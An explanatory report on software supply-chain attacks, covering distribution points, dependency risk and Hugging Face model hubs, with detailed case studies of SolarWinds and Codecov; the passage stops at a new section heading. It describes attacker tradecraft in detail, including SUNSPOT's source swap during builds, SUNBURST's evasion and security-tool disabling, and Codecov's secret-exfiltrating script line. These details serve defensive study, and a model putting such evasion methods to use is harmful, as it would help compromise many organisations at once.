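# Supply-chain compromise at distribution points: SolarWinds, Codecov, xz-utils, package registries and AI model hubs

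## How software and AI models travel from their makers to their users

A software supply-chain compromise is an attack in which someone alters a program before it reaches its users. The attacker changes a file at a place where many users get it, and ordinary downloads and updates carry the change to all of them, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each computer separately. The three standard examples are SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software (2020); Codecov, a service that measures how much of a program its tests exercise (2021); and xz-utils, a set of compression tools present on most Linux systems (2024). AI models reach their users by much the same routes, and AI developers also install a lot of ordinary software, so attackers can target AI development through either models or software.

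An artifact is the file that users receive, such as an installer, a package, a container image (a program bundled with the system files it needs) or a model file. A distribution point is any place that builds, stores or serves artifacts for many users.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is a widely used industry specification, now at version 1.2, that splits the path between maker and user into lettered steps and gives a real attack for almost every one. Some of those attacks appear below.

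### One release, step by step

Take an imaginary company that is about to publish version 2.4 of an invoicing program.

The code starts in a source repository, usually one that runs on Git, a tool that records each change as a "commit". Git identifies each commit by a digest, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Changing one byte changes the digest. With SHA-256, a common method, the digest is 64 characters long whether the file is a tiny script or a 200-gigabyte model. The code can be altered at this step by developers with write access, anyone who steals a developer's login, and whoever runs the server. All three kinds of tampering have happened. In SLSA's examples, a contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, pushed a commit that redirected funds to the contractor, and an attacker who took over the Git server of the PHP programming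 language inserted two malicious commits. The next machine in the chain checks only that it received the commit it requested. A human reviewer, if the project has one, has to judge whether the change was wanted.

The next machine is the build server, which turns source code into artifacts. Most projects use continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds, tests and releases code after each change, usually on machines that hold secrets such as passwords and signing keys. In SLSA's model, someone triggers a build with a few parameters, the platform fetches an initial set of outside packages and prepares an environment, and the build then runs arbitrary steps, which may download more packages. So a person who controls the build script, the machine or any of the downloaded tools can change the result without touching the source repository. The next step receives a finished file, which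 doesn't by itself show whether the reviewed source produced it. A provenance record is meant to supply this information through a signed statement of which source code, build system and steps produced the artifact.

The company then signs the program, which proves that the holder of a particular key or identity approved a file with a given digest. The company's software computes the digest and combines it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify the signature and check that the file still has the same digest. Any later change to the file invalidates the signature, but signing doesn't detect earlier tampering, so the company can unknowingly sign a compromised file. Someone who steals the key can sign any file. Users also need to know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign with their own key.

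Open-source projects often publish a release archive as well, or instead. This is a compressed bundle of the source files for each version. Its contents can differ from the repository, because maintainers commonly add generated files and whoever makes the archive decides what goes in. SLSA classifies a ZIP file of source code as a package, not as source, because somebody built it from something else. Reading every line of the repository therefore does not guarantee that a reviewer has seen everything in the archive.

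The artifact then goes to a download site or to a package registry, a public service that stores software packages and serves them by name and version. JavaScript developers use npm and Python developers use PyPI. To release a new version under an existing name, a person or a CI job needs a publishing credential, which is a password, token or identity that the registry accepts for that name. The registry checks the credential but generally does not check that the package matches any source code. A plain download site has even fewer checks, since anyone who can write to its storage can overwrite the file.

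Registries supply a digest with each package, and the user's installer compares it with the file that arrives. This catches damage and tampering in transit, but it doesn't catch a malicious file that an attacker uploaded through the registry's normal upload process, because the registry computed the digest from that file. A digest is useful evidence only if it reached the user by a different route from the file, or earlier.

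Larger organisations put a package cache between the registry and their own machines. This internal server fetches packages from public registries, keeps copies and serves them to staff and build servers. Its administrators can change what it serves, and so can an intruder. Public mirrors, which copy a whole registry for outsiders, carry the same risk. SLSA cites a researcher who ran mirrors for several popular registries and could have used them to distribute malicious packages. A cache can also lengthen the exposure window, which is the time between a tampered artifact first becoming available and its removal. Even if the registry deletes a bad package within an hour, the cache may keep serving its copy.

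The final stage is the user's machine, where many packages run their own scripts during installation with the permissions of whoever ran the install command. By then, the only remaining check is any security software running on the machine.

### Names that move

Users usually request software by name rather than by digest, and many names can be pointed at new content. For example, publishers move the "latest" tag on a container image to each new release. A Git branch such as "main" moves with every commit. A repository's owner can also delete a Git tag such as "v1.0.0" and recreate it on a different commit, even though the tag looks permanent. npm rejects a second upload under an existing version number, while many container registries let the publisher overwrite one.

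The remedy is pinning, which means requesting an exact version or digest instead of whatever is newest under a name. Pinning to a digest is the strongest kind, because no one can substitute different bytes under the same digest. However, security fixes stop arriving until somebody updates the pin. Pinning also guarantees only that the file is the same as before, so if it was bad when it was chosen, every later build will fetch the bad file. The first draft of SLSA required pinned dependencies at its highest level. The current version has no such level, and lists the requirement as one that may or may not return.

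### People the user never chose

A dependency is a package that a program needs in order to build or run. Suppose the invoicing program's developers picked three: one to fetch web pages, one to handle tables and one to write PDF files. These have dependencies too, say four for the web package, five for the table package and three for the PDF package, with no overlap. Installing the program then installs 3 + 12 = 15 packages. If two different people hold publishing credentials for each package, 30 people can send code to every user of the program. Only six of them publish packages that the program's developers picked, and the users picked none of the 15 packages themselves.

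If each of the twelve has two more dependencies, there are 39 packages and 78 people in total. If each person's account has a one in a thousand chance of being taken over by an attacker in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is taken over is 1 − 0.999⁷⁸, or about 7.5%, compared with 0.6% for the original six people. These numbers are invented, and real packages share dependencies and maintainers, which lowers the count, but most of the risk still comes from packages that the developers may never have heard of.

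The risk is greater when dependencies aren't pinned to exact versions. Developers often accept a range, such as any version 3, so a release that a stranger published this morning can enter a build this afternoon without anyone choosing it. Users also couldn't infer much about the other 39 packages from a good rating for the invoicing program, since SLSA grades each artifact separately from its dependencies. It does this because, if a grade required every dependency to have the same grade, everyone would have to wait for the packages at the start of the chain to qualify first.

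### What a model repository holds

AI models have distribution points of their own, called model hubs: public services that store models and datasets and serve them by name. The dominant one is Hugging Face. It keeps each model in a Git repository, which Hugging Face describes as a version-controlled folder. For a language model the folder typically contains:

- the weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produced, in one or more very large files;
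- a configuration file that gives the model's architecture, such as its type and number of layers;
- the tokenizer, a set of tables and rules for cutting text into the units that the model processes;
- a chat template, which turns a conversation into the exact text that the model reads;
- sometimes Python code, for models whose design the standard libraries do not support.

Despite its name, the template is a small program. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that it is written in a templating language called Jinja2, and that the software running the model passes the conversation through it before every reply. The template is usually in a file called `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`. In GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer, it is stored in the model file itself, in a metadata table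 before the weights, so a person who downloads "just the weights" in that format also gets the template.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) found that 36,697 of the 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%, had their own Python code. On PyTorch Hub, a much smaller collection, all 26 repositories relied on custom code.

Fetching a model takes one line of Python:

`AutoModel.from_pretrained("org/model-name")`

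The line contains only a name. *B615*, a rule in Bandit, a scanner for insecure Python code, flags it as unsafe. The rule also flags versions that add `revision="main"` or `revision="v1.0.0"`, because an attacker who can write to the repository could replace the files behind either label. It recommends pinning to a specific commit. Callers can do this because, according to Hugging Face's *Downloading files*, the revision can be a branch name, a tag or a commit hash (the commit's digest). An answer in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* distinguishes the revision the caller requests from the fixed commit the software finds for it. Two machines that run the same unpinned line a week apart can load different models without reporting an error.

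Even within one company, code can differ in how it chooses which version of a model to download. A download helper in NVIDIA's *utils.hf download utils* takes the latest version on the main branch if the caller gives no revision. The code in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_retriever.utils.hf_model_registry* keeps a list of approved commits and by default stops with an error if a model is not on it. If a developer turns off this strict setting, the code logs a warning and falls back to the main branch.

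Anyone who can write to a model's repository can change the model. On an organisation's account, that includes every member by default, though Hugging Face lets administrators set narrower roles. It also offers malware scanning and signed commits. Around 2026 the hub added a second kind of storage, called "buckets", for training checkpoints and other large files that change often. Buckets keep no version history, so unlike repositories they have no commit log to show that a file was replaced.

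The path for a model is also shorter than the path for the invoicing program, which is a disadvantage. Training replaces the build, and outsiders usually have neither the data nor the computing power to repeat it. They also have no readable source to compare with the weights. Documentation is limited too. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) tried to generate ingredients lists for public models from what their repositories disclose. The lists scored an average of 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, and model cards, the pages that describe the models, supplied an average of only 19.51% of the documentation that the measure covered.

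### The size of the hub

Düzgün counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026, during a scan that found five malicious files. The count fits the earlier growth reported in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, which used a snapshot of 2,942,466 models. Users had created 100,576 of these in 2022 and 1,145,805 in 2025. The 2025 rate was more than 3,000 a day, far too many for people to inspect by hand.

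Counts of other items on Hugging Face are less reliable. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) found over 800,000 datasets and more than a million Spaces, which are small web applications that often demonstrate a model. Hugging Face claims 1.5 million of each. The study does clearly show that people build on the models unevenly. Only 2.24% of models had a link to any Space, and the top tenth of those accounted for 79.8% of the links. An attacker who wants to reach many users therefore needs to take over one of the few popular models or imitate one convincingly.

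### Where the three classic attacks entered

SLSA places SolarWinds at the build step. The attackers altered the program while the build server was producing it, so the company put its own valid signature on the tampered version. The Codecov attack happened at publication, when an attacker used leaked credentials to put a malicious file into the storage bucket from which users downloaded directly. The original file was sound, so comparing the download with the original's digest would have exposed the replacement.

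The xz-utils compromise involved no break-in. The person who made the release was authorised to do so, and the account and signature were both valid. The closest entry in SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* is the insider threat, in which an authorised person introduces an unauthorised change. Version 1.0 of the specification did not address this threat. Version 1.2 added requirements for how projects accept changes to their source code. These can require a second person to review a change, but the review helps little if the reviewer trusts the contributor or if the change is only in the release archive.

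## Tampering inside the build server: SolarWinds

Orion is a suite of programs for monitoring and managing an organisation's internal network. Its maker, SolarWinds, had sold it to many Fortune 500 companies and a broad range of US federal agencies (Krebs on Security, 2021). Between March and June 2020, the company released Orion updates that contained a backdoor, hidden code that lets an outsider give commands to the machine it runs on. A backdoor on a network-management server is unusually useful to an attacker because the server has to be able to reach most other machines on the network.

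The attackers used two main pieces of malware. SUNSPOT ran on SolarWinds' build server and inserted a backdoor into Orion. That backdoor, SUNBURST, ran on customers' servers. In April 2021 the US and UK governments attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, as MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023) records.

### How SUNSPOT changed a build

The most detailed account of the build server is CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, by a security company that helped SolarWinds investigate. The copy of SUNSPOT that it analysed carries a build date of 20 February 2020. A scheduled task started the program whenever the server booted. Its filename resembled that of a Windows component, and it kept an encrypted log under a name that looked like a VMware file. It then worked as follows:

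1. Once a second, SUNSPOT went through the programs running on the server and looked for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft tool that manages the compilation of source code.
2. When it found one, it read that process's memory to find out which project MsBuild was compiling. If the project wasn't Orion, SUNSPOT left the build alone.
3. For an Orion build, it computed the digest of one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and compared it with the value that the attackers expected. It also decrypted its own malicious version of the file and checked the digest of that. It continued only if both matched.
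4. It saved a backup of the original file and put the malicious version in its place under the same name, before the compiler had read it.
5. The compiler processed the malicious file along with the rest of Orion in the normal way.
6. When MsBuild exited, SUNSPOT put the original file back and deleted the backup.

Much of this process was designed to avoid breaking a build. A failed build would have sent SolarWinds' developers looking for the cause, and they might have found SUNSPOT. The digest checks in step 3 guarded against the two most likely failures, a malicious file that was no longer compatible with the rest of Orion and a decryption error that would have passed corrupted source code to the compiler. But the checks also meant that if a SolarWinds developer had edited InventoryManager.cs for any reason, SUNSPOT would have stopped inserting the backdoor until the attackers supplied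 a new version.

The attackers also told the compiler to suppress warnings around their own code, so the backdoor's lines wouldn't appear in the build logs. They started SUNBURST from an existing Orion function and added code to ignore any errors SUNBURST caused. SUNSPOT had a stop signal that let it finish any swap in progress before it exited. CrowdStrike thinks the operators wanted a safer way to stop it than killing the process, which could have left the source code half changed.

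All of this required good knowledge of how SolarWinds built Orion. The attackers had plenty of time to acquire it, and SolarWinds later found signs that they had copied files that probably contained source code for Orion and other products.

### Why the repository stayed clean and the signature was valid

SUNSPOT changed the build server's working copy of the source code, which the server had fetched to compile, and never committed the changes to the repository. SolarWinds could therefore report in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* (May 2021) that the attackers had not modified its source code repository. Every commit still had the correct digest, and a reviewer who read all of Orion's source code would have found nothing wrong.

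Checking the files on the build server might not have helped much either. They matched the repository before the compiler started and again after it finished, so a comparison at either point would have passed. To detect the tampering, someone had to watch the files during compilation or examine the finished program.

SolarWinds signed Orion after compiling it, so the tampered file carried a valid signature and the attackers didn't need to steal the key. Downloading the update from SolarWinds didn't protect customers either. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that FireEye, the security company that uncovered the attack, had found the attackers' signed updates on SolarWinds' own update website. A digest published next to the download would have matched the tampered file too.

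The attackers couldn't easily fake the result of compiling the same source on a machine they didn't control. SolarWinds has since begun building its software in three separate environments, each with different credentials, and comparing the results. An intruder would have to tamper with all three in the same way.

SolarWinds found no SUNBURST in more than 70 of its other products. That fits the design of SUNSPOT, which tampered only with Orion builds.

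### What SUNBURST did on a customer's server

The backdoor reached customers inside a signed plugin that Orion loads as part of its normal operation. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020), a FireEye analysis, describes a long series of checks that the backdoor made before contacting its command-and-control server.

The backdoor first confirmed that it was running inside the expected Orion process. It then checked the date on the plugin file and did nothing until the file was 12 to 14 days old, with the exact threshold chosen at random. A company that tested the update for a week would have seen only normal behaviour. Waiting a few days before installing new releases would not have helped either, because nobody identified the backdoor for months.

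SUNBURST also quit if the server didn't belong to a Windows domain, a group of computers and accounts that an organisation manages centrally. It had a list of domains to avoid too, such as those with "solarwinds", "test" or the name of a particular lab in their names. Eckels and colleagues suspect that these were SolarWinds' internal networks. If so, the company could have run its product in its own labs indefinitely without activating the backdoor.

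SUNBURST next checked for security software. If it found certain programs or drivers, it paused and tried again later. For certain security services, it instead changed a Windows setting so that they wouldn't start after the next reboot. Having one of these services therefore didn't necessarily protect a customer.

The attackers began selecting targets only after this, using DNS, the internet's directory for turning names into numeric addresses. SUNBURST looked up a random-looking name under a domain that the attackers controlled. In the malware's first phase, that name contained an encoded form of the customer's own domain name, so the attackers could work out which organisation had installed the update.

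The attackers' server replied with an IP address. Depending on the range the address fell into, SUNBURST kept waiting, activated or shut down permanently. For a customer of interest, a further reply named a second server, which sent SUNBURST detailed commands over ordinary web traffic. SUNBURST could then copy files, start programs, change settings and reboot the machine. The traffic imitated a protocol that Orion uses to send data to SolarWinds.

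This arrangement let the attackers work through a long list of organisations and leave most of them alone, which reduced their workload. It also reduced the risk of discovery, because an inactive copy did little more than look up domain names at irregular intervals.

In the networks they chose to pursue, the attackers installed additional malware, forged sign-in tokens for cloud services, and stole email from executives and IT staff, according to MITRE. They also routinely deleted their backdoors once they had another way in, so removing Orion could leave them inside the network. For the same reason, Eckels and colleagues warn that a permanently disabled copy of SUNBURST doesn't prove that its operators did nothing before disabling it.

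### From first access to discovery

The attackers were inside SolarWinds' systems by January 2019 at the latest. The company's May 2021 update says that they had access to its development environment and internal systems, including email, for at least nine months before their test run in October 2019. Many accounts say that the intrusion began in September 2019. That date comes from SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, published in January 2021, which gave it as the earliest suspicious activity investigators had found by then.

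Sources also differ slightly on the date of the test run, in which the attackers inserted harmless code to see whether they could change Orion unnoticed. SolarWinds dates it to October 2019, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets, dates it to November in its later lawsuit against the company (SEC, 2023). October is probably right for the first altered release, because Unit 42, a threat-research team, found two samples of modified Orion software from that month. Customers received the test code in a normal update, and it raised no alarm.

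FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds that Orion was compromised, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | Attackers gain access to SolarWinds' internal systems | SolarWinds |
| September 2019 | Earliest suspicious activity in the company's first timeline, which it later revised | SolarWinds |
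| October 2019 | An Orion release carries the attackers' harmless test code | SolarWinds |
| 20 February 2020 | Build date of the known copy of SUNSPOT | CrowdStrike |
| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds releases Orion versions containing SUNBURST | SolarWinds |
| June 2020 | Attackers remove their code from SolarWinds' environment | SolarWinds |
| November 2020 | FireEye detects an intrusion into its own systems | GAO |
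| 12 December 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the attack | SolarWinds |
| 13 December 2020 | FireEye publishes its first analysis of SUNBURST | Eckels and colleagues |

Roughly nine months passed between the first tampered release and its discovery. The clean-up in June did not help customers who had already installed a tampered release, because their copies of the backdoor kept running. It did keep SUNBURST out of later Orion builds, and anyone who inspected the build process that autumn would have had less to find.

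SolarWinds acknowledged in January 2021 that two earlier support requests might, with hindsight, be related to SUNBURST. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies but had not found the cause. The SEC's complaint gives a harsher account, alleging that a US government agency told SolarWinds in June 2020 that Orion was trying to contact unknown websites, and that a security company reported similar behaviour in October. When the security company asked whether SolarWinds had seen this before, an employee allegedly said no and then messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied."

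FireEye succeeded because it examined the product SolarWinds had shipped. The complaint doesn't name the company that contacted SolarWinds on 12 December, but the description fits FireEye. That company reverse-engineered the Orion software, working back from the finished program towards readable code, and found the malicious code within days. SolarWinds' security chief, Timothy Brown, testified that once he had this code, the link to both earlier cases became apparent extremely quickly.

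How the attackers first got in remains unknown. In May 2021 SolarWinds named three likely routes: a previously unknown flaw in another company's software or device, password guessing, or a trick such as a phishing email. It didn't rule out others. The SEC's complaint alleges that in January 2019 the attackers used stolen credentials to connect to the company's remote-access VPN from a device that SolarWinds didn't manage. A network engineer had allegedly pointed out that weakness months before. The January 2019 date matches SolarWinds' revised timeline, but this may not have been the attackers' first entry. They must already have obtained the credentials somehow, and TechTarget quotes the SEC as conceding that they might have entered earlier and by other means.

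### How many organisations the attackers reached

The figure of 18,000 comes from SolarWinds' download records and is an upper limit on the number of customers who received the backdoor. According to Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*, the company notified about 33,000 Orion customers in December 2020 and estimated that fewer than 18,000 of them might have an affected version. An FBI statement on the Department of Justice website gives the number as "more than 16,000".

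Estimates of how many organisations the attackers exploited further are far lower:

- On 5 January 2021, the agencies leading the US response had identified fewer than ten federal agencies, with the count of private victims still open, according to CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021).
- On 17 February, White House official Anne Neuberger put the total at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, as Fox (2021), in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*, reported.
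- The FBI statement also counts nine federal agencies, with fewer than 100 organisations outside government.
- In May, SolarWinds estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 of its customers through SUNBURST.

If the true number is about 100, the attackers pursued roughly one in every 180 customers who downloaded the update. Part of the gap exists because some customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers with no internet access, where SUNBURST couldn't contact its operators. SolarWinds believes that only a very small proportion of the remaining servers contacted the attackers' command server. It based this on a sample of DNS data, so its figure is an estimate, not a list of confirmed victims.

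The counts also cover different things. SolarWinds counted customers whom the attackers hacked through SUNBURST. According to MITRE, the same attackers guessed passwords, sent phishing emails and abused accounts at cloud resellers, so an organisation could be a victim of the campaign without using the tampered update. This may explain some of the early reports of more than 250 breached organisations, which Vumetric's *SolarWinds Shares More Information on Cyberattack Impact, Initial Access Vector* (2021) mentions. Investigators were also still looking for victims when those reports appeared.

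SolarWinds had reason to report a low number, but the government's counts are close to its own. Later reports that repeat these figures add less support than they seem to. Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents* shows that the GAO took the count of nine agencies from a National Security Council official and the other two figures from SolarWinds.

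The number of downloads and the number of known compromises both matter for judging this kind of attack. According to MeriTalk, Neuberger stressed that the 18,000 downloads gave the attackers potential access well beyond the known compromises. Isolated servers protected some customers, but most of the others escaped further harm because the attackers chose not to target them. The attackers were spies who wanted particular information and had reason to avoid detection. A criminal group with the same access might have tried to extort money from every customer it could reach.

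### What followed in law

In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity, which led to new conditions for companies selling software to the federal government. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, introduced a requirement that suppliers attest to following certain secure development practices. The standard attestation form followed in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

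The government-wide requirement to collect attestations ended on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), OMB director Vought called it "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real security. Agencies may still use the form, and they may write contracts that require a supplier to provide a list of its software's components on request. The memo doesn't mention Executive Order 14028, which an OMB director has no power to revoke. The Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the requirement into federal procurement rules (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026).

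Unlike Vought, the industry group SAFECode didn't find the attestation especially burdensome, Lipner writes on its behalf in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*. Its main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's own framework for secure development. An attestation describes how a supplier generally works. It might push a company to protect its build servers better, but a customer can't use it to tell whether a particular update contains something like SUNBURST.

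The SEC's case against SolarWinds and Brown is over. The regulator sued them on 30 October 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security practices and known risks. On 18 July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, including those about SolarWinds' official filings and its disclosures after the attack (Downes, Friedlander and Prager, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*). The main surviving claim was that a security statement on the company's website had been fraudulent (Jenner & Block, *Key Takeaways from the Motion to Dismiss Ruling in SEC v. SolarWinds*).

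On 20 November 2025 the two sides agreed to dismiss the remaining claims. SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision as an exercise of the regulator's discretion. The dismissal is "with prejudice", so the SEC cannot bring the same claims again. The case never went to trial, and the complaint's claims about the VPN and the missed warnings remain allegations.

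## Replacing a hosted script: Codecov

Codecov's customers used a script called the Bash Uploader to send Codecov the results of their software tests. Between 31 January and 1 April 2021, an attacker repeatedly replaced the script with a version that also sent customers' passwords and access keys to the attacker's server. The attacker needed only a leaked storage key and one extra line in the script, whereas the SolarWinds attackers had to learn how SolarWinds built Orion and write malware to fit.

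### Why CI jobs downloaded the script every time

After testing a program, a CI job can report which lines of code the tests ran. The Bash Uploader detected which CI service it was running on, collected these reports and sent them to Codecov.

Codecov told customers to add one line to their CI configuration that downloaded the script from codecov.io and passed it straight to Bash, a program that executes commands. CI services usually start each job on a clean machine, so the line fetched the script again on every run. *Validating the Bash Script on CI* (Hu, 2021) explains that Codecov was always updating the script. Customers received each fix without doing anything, and would receive a malicious change in the same way. Because Bash ran the script as it arrived, they had no chance to check it first.

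Some customers used the script without adding that line, because Codecov's add-ons for the CI services GitHub Actions, CircleCI and Bitrise also ran the Bash Uploader. The attack affected those add-ons too.

### A key in an old image layer

The attacker found the key in a different Codecov product, a public Docker container image for customers who ran Codecov on their own servers. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), an intermediate layer of the image contained the key, which gave access to the company's Google Cloud Storage account. The Bash Uploader was stored there, and the key let the attacker overwrite it.

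A Docker image is a stack of layers. Each build step that changes files adds a layer containing only those changes. Suppose the first step copies in a key, the second uses it to download something, and the third deletes it. The third layer can't remove the key from the first, so it adds a marker that hides the key from programs running in the finished image. The first layer is still part of the image, and anyone who downloads the image can open that layer and read the key. Git repositories have the same problem, since deleting a password in a new commit leaves it in the older commits.

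Codecov blamed an error in its process for creating images, but didn't give the exact steps or explain why the image contained a key that could overwrite a public script. A read-only key would have leaked the same way, but the attacker couldn't have used it to change anything.

After the attack, Codecov revoked the key and changed how it builds public images. It now uses either squashing, which merges an image's layers into one that contains only the final files, or multistage builds, which do the build work in a temporary image and copy only the finished files into the published one. It also deleted the old images from the Docker Hub registry. Revoking the key was the essential step, because people could still have copies of the old images.

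Many others have made this kind of mistake. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (2023) cites an earlier study that found leaked secrets in 46,076 of 6.3 million images on Docker Hub, or about 0.7%. That study covered only Dockerfiles, the build instructions for images, so it probably missed many secrets in the images' other files.

Customers who had installed the leaky image were mostly safe because their CI jobs normally fetched the Bash Uploader from their own Codecov server, where the attacker hadn't changed it.

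### One added line

Developers usually give a CI job its secrets through environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. This keeps the secrets out of the source code, but the values are plain text. According to *Ambush from All Sides* (2024), a study of CI security, nothing protects them from a malicious script in the same job.

The attacker's line sent an outside server all the environment variables the script could read and the addresses of the job's source repository. The addresses would have helped the attacker work out whose secrets these were and where to try them. The line displayed no progress or error messages, gave up after half a second if the server didn't respond, and ignored any failure. As with SUNSPOT, a broken build would have drawn attention.

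The malicious version was available only intermittently. Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) reports 108 separate periods of tampering over the two months but does not explain the gaps. Codecov's own updates may have overwritten the attacker's version until the attacker restored it, or the attacker may have removed it at times to avoid notice. A customer who inspected the script once could easily have seen a clean copy.

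The attacker also tried to disguise the receiving server. Rapid7, a security company that was itself a victim, describes in *Securing the Supply Chain* what it found in its records of internet-wide scans. The first server appeared around 1 February and redirected web visitors to Codecov's real website, so anyone who looked up the suspicious address might have taken it for part of Codecov. The redirect had disappeared by 22 February, presumably because the server's owner noticed the changes. Around 7 March the attacker set up a second server that looked more like Codecov's own hosting. Rapid7's scans last detected it on 1 April, the day Codecov repaired the script.

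### The customer who compared digests

Codecov published digests of the Bash Uploader on GitHub. On the morning of 1 April, a customer computed the SHA-256 digest of the script they had downloaded, saw that it didn't match the one on GitHub, and emailed Codecov. The company removed the malicious line that day.

The check worked because the script was in Google's storage and its digest was on GitHub. The leaked key let the attacker change the script but gave no access to Codecov's GitHub account. Rapid7 advises all software suppliers to keep software and its digest in separate systems, so that an attacker has to break into both.

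Still, nobody reported a mismatch for 60 days, which suggests that few customers were checking. Codecov later admitted that it hadn't made the method visible enough and that some of its own add-ons didn't use it. A customer using one of those add-ons could run the tampered script even though Codecov had published the information needed to detect it.

In May, Codecov published instructions for saving the script and comparing it with the digests on GitHub before running it. Because the script changed often, the instructions included a step to look up the digests for the downloaded version. Rapid7 suggests a stricter approach: customers keep their own copy of such a script and compare each new version with the old one before switching. This would have kept the malicious line out, unless a customer had copied the script during one of the 108 periods and missed the extra line.

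Codecov later replaced the Bash Uploader with a signed program and scheduled the old script to stop working on 1 February 2022.

### What the stolen secrets opened

Repairing the script stopped the theft, but the attacker could keep using stolen secrets until their owners replaced them. Most customers had no reason to do that before 15 April, when Codecov announced the breach. The company said it had needed the two weeks to investigate and give customers accurate information.

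The attacker was active during that fortnight. Coalition, a cyber-insurance company, had already stopped using Codecov, but a read-only token that Codecov had used to access Coalition's GitHub account may still have leaked. Coalition's *Incident report in response to the recent Codecov breach* dates the copying of its repositories to 12 April. Because Coalition was no longer a user, Codecov didn't warn it before the public announcement, and it found out from GitHub on 22 April.

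Mercari, a Japanese online marketplace, had a worse time. The attacker used stolen credentials to access its GitHub repositories several times from 31 January, and then much more between 13 and 18 April, according to Mercari (2021). The company began revoking exposed credentials on 16 April, but didn't know that anyone had used them until GitHub contacted it a week later. The copied code contained personal information that Mercari's own rules banned from GitHub:

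- 17,085 records of payouts to users, including bank account numbers
- 7,966 records about business partners
- 2,615 records about employees
- 223 records from customer support and an event

It also contained more internal credentials, which Mercari then had to replace as well.

Aptible's *Codecov Bash Uploader Compromise* (2021) gives an idea of what the attacker was looking for. Aptible, a hosting company, had three credentials in the affected CI settings: a GitHub token, a password for uploading container images and a password for deploying applications. Its investigation found that the attacker had used only the GitHub token and had downloaded several repositories with it.

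Other companies also reported that the attacker had accessed their source code:

- Twilio, which sells communications software, found a small number of customers' email addresses in one of the copied repositories.
- Rapid7 (2021) had used the Bash Uploader on just one CI server, for internal tools. The attacker still reached some of those tools' source code, along with internal credentials and security-alert data about some customers.
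- Confluent, a data-processing company, reported read-only access to its private repositories. It replaced a signing key as a precaution.
- Project-management company Monday.com said that the attacker had accessed a read-only copy of its source code, according to TechRadar's *Monday.com says its source code was hit in recent cyberattack*.

The most dangerous secret was probably a private key belonging to HashiCorp, the maker of Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud infrastructure. The key was in HashiCorp's affected CI settings, and the company used it to sign lists of digests for its downloads. Someone with the key could have added a malicious program's digest to a list and signed it with a valid signature. They would still have needed to get the program to users, for example by breaking into HashiCorp's download site or setting up a fake one.

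HashiCorp (2021) found no evidence that anyone had misused the key or altered its software. By 22 April it had revoked the key, created a new one and re-signed most of its existing releases. Terraform automatically checks signatures on the plugins it downloads, so HashiCorp then had to release new versions that recognised the new key. HashiCorp's macOS and Windows signatures, and those on its Linux packages, used other keys and weren't affected.

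None of these companies reported changes to their code. The attacker may only have wanted to read it, and some of the stolen tokens didn't permit changes. With a token that did, the attacker could have inserted malicious code into a victim's products and started another supply-chain attack.

### Customers and confirmed victims

Codecov had more than 29,000 customers, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. Federal Investigators Are Reportedly Looking Into Codecov Security Breach*. The number of victims is unknown but almost certainly far lower. Some customers used other upload tools that didn't contain the Bash script. Others would have run it only when the clean version was available, or in jobs without valuable secrets. Even customers who replaced their credentials weren't necessarily victims. WSO2's *Codecov supply chain breach*, for example, reports that the software company used Codecov on certain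 public repositories, replaced its credentials on 15 April and found no evidence of a compromise.

The main estimate of actual break-ins comes from Reuters' *Codecov hackers breached hundreds of restricted customer sites* (2021), which cites unnamed investigators. Confluent wrote that the attacks affected more than 1,000 customers, but it gave no source and didn't define "affected", so its count may include customers whose secrets leaked but whose systems nobody entered.

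Few victims came forward at first. In mid-May, The Record's *Security firm Rapid7 says Codecov hackers accessed some of its source code* listed four companies that had publicly admitted being affected: HashiCorp, Confluent, Twilio and Rapid7. The list omitted Aptible, which had published its report in April, and included HashiCorp, which had reported an exposed key but no confirmed break-in. Public admissions are also a poor guide to the total because some victims had no duty to disclose. Coalition, for example, said it had no formal obligation but chose to publish anyway.

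Codecov had better information than outsiders, and from 29 April it told individual customers which of their variables might have leaked. But it described its evidence as incomplete, and its post-mortem gives no total. The figure of "hundreds" is plausible, but it depends mostly on one news report.

### A small tool with access to everything

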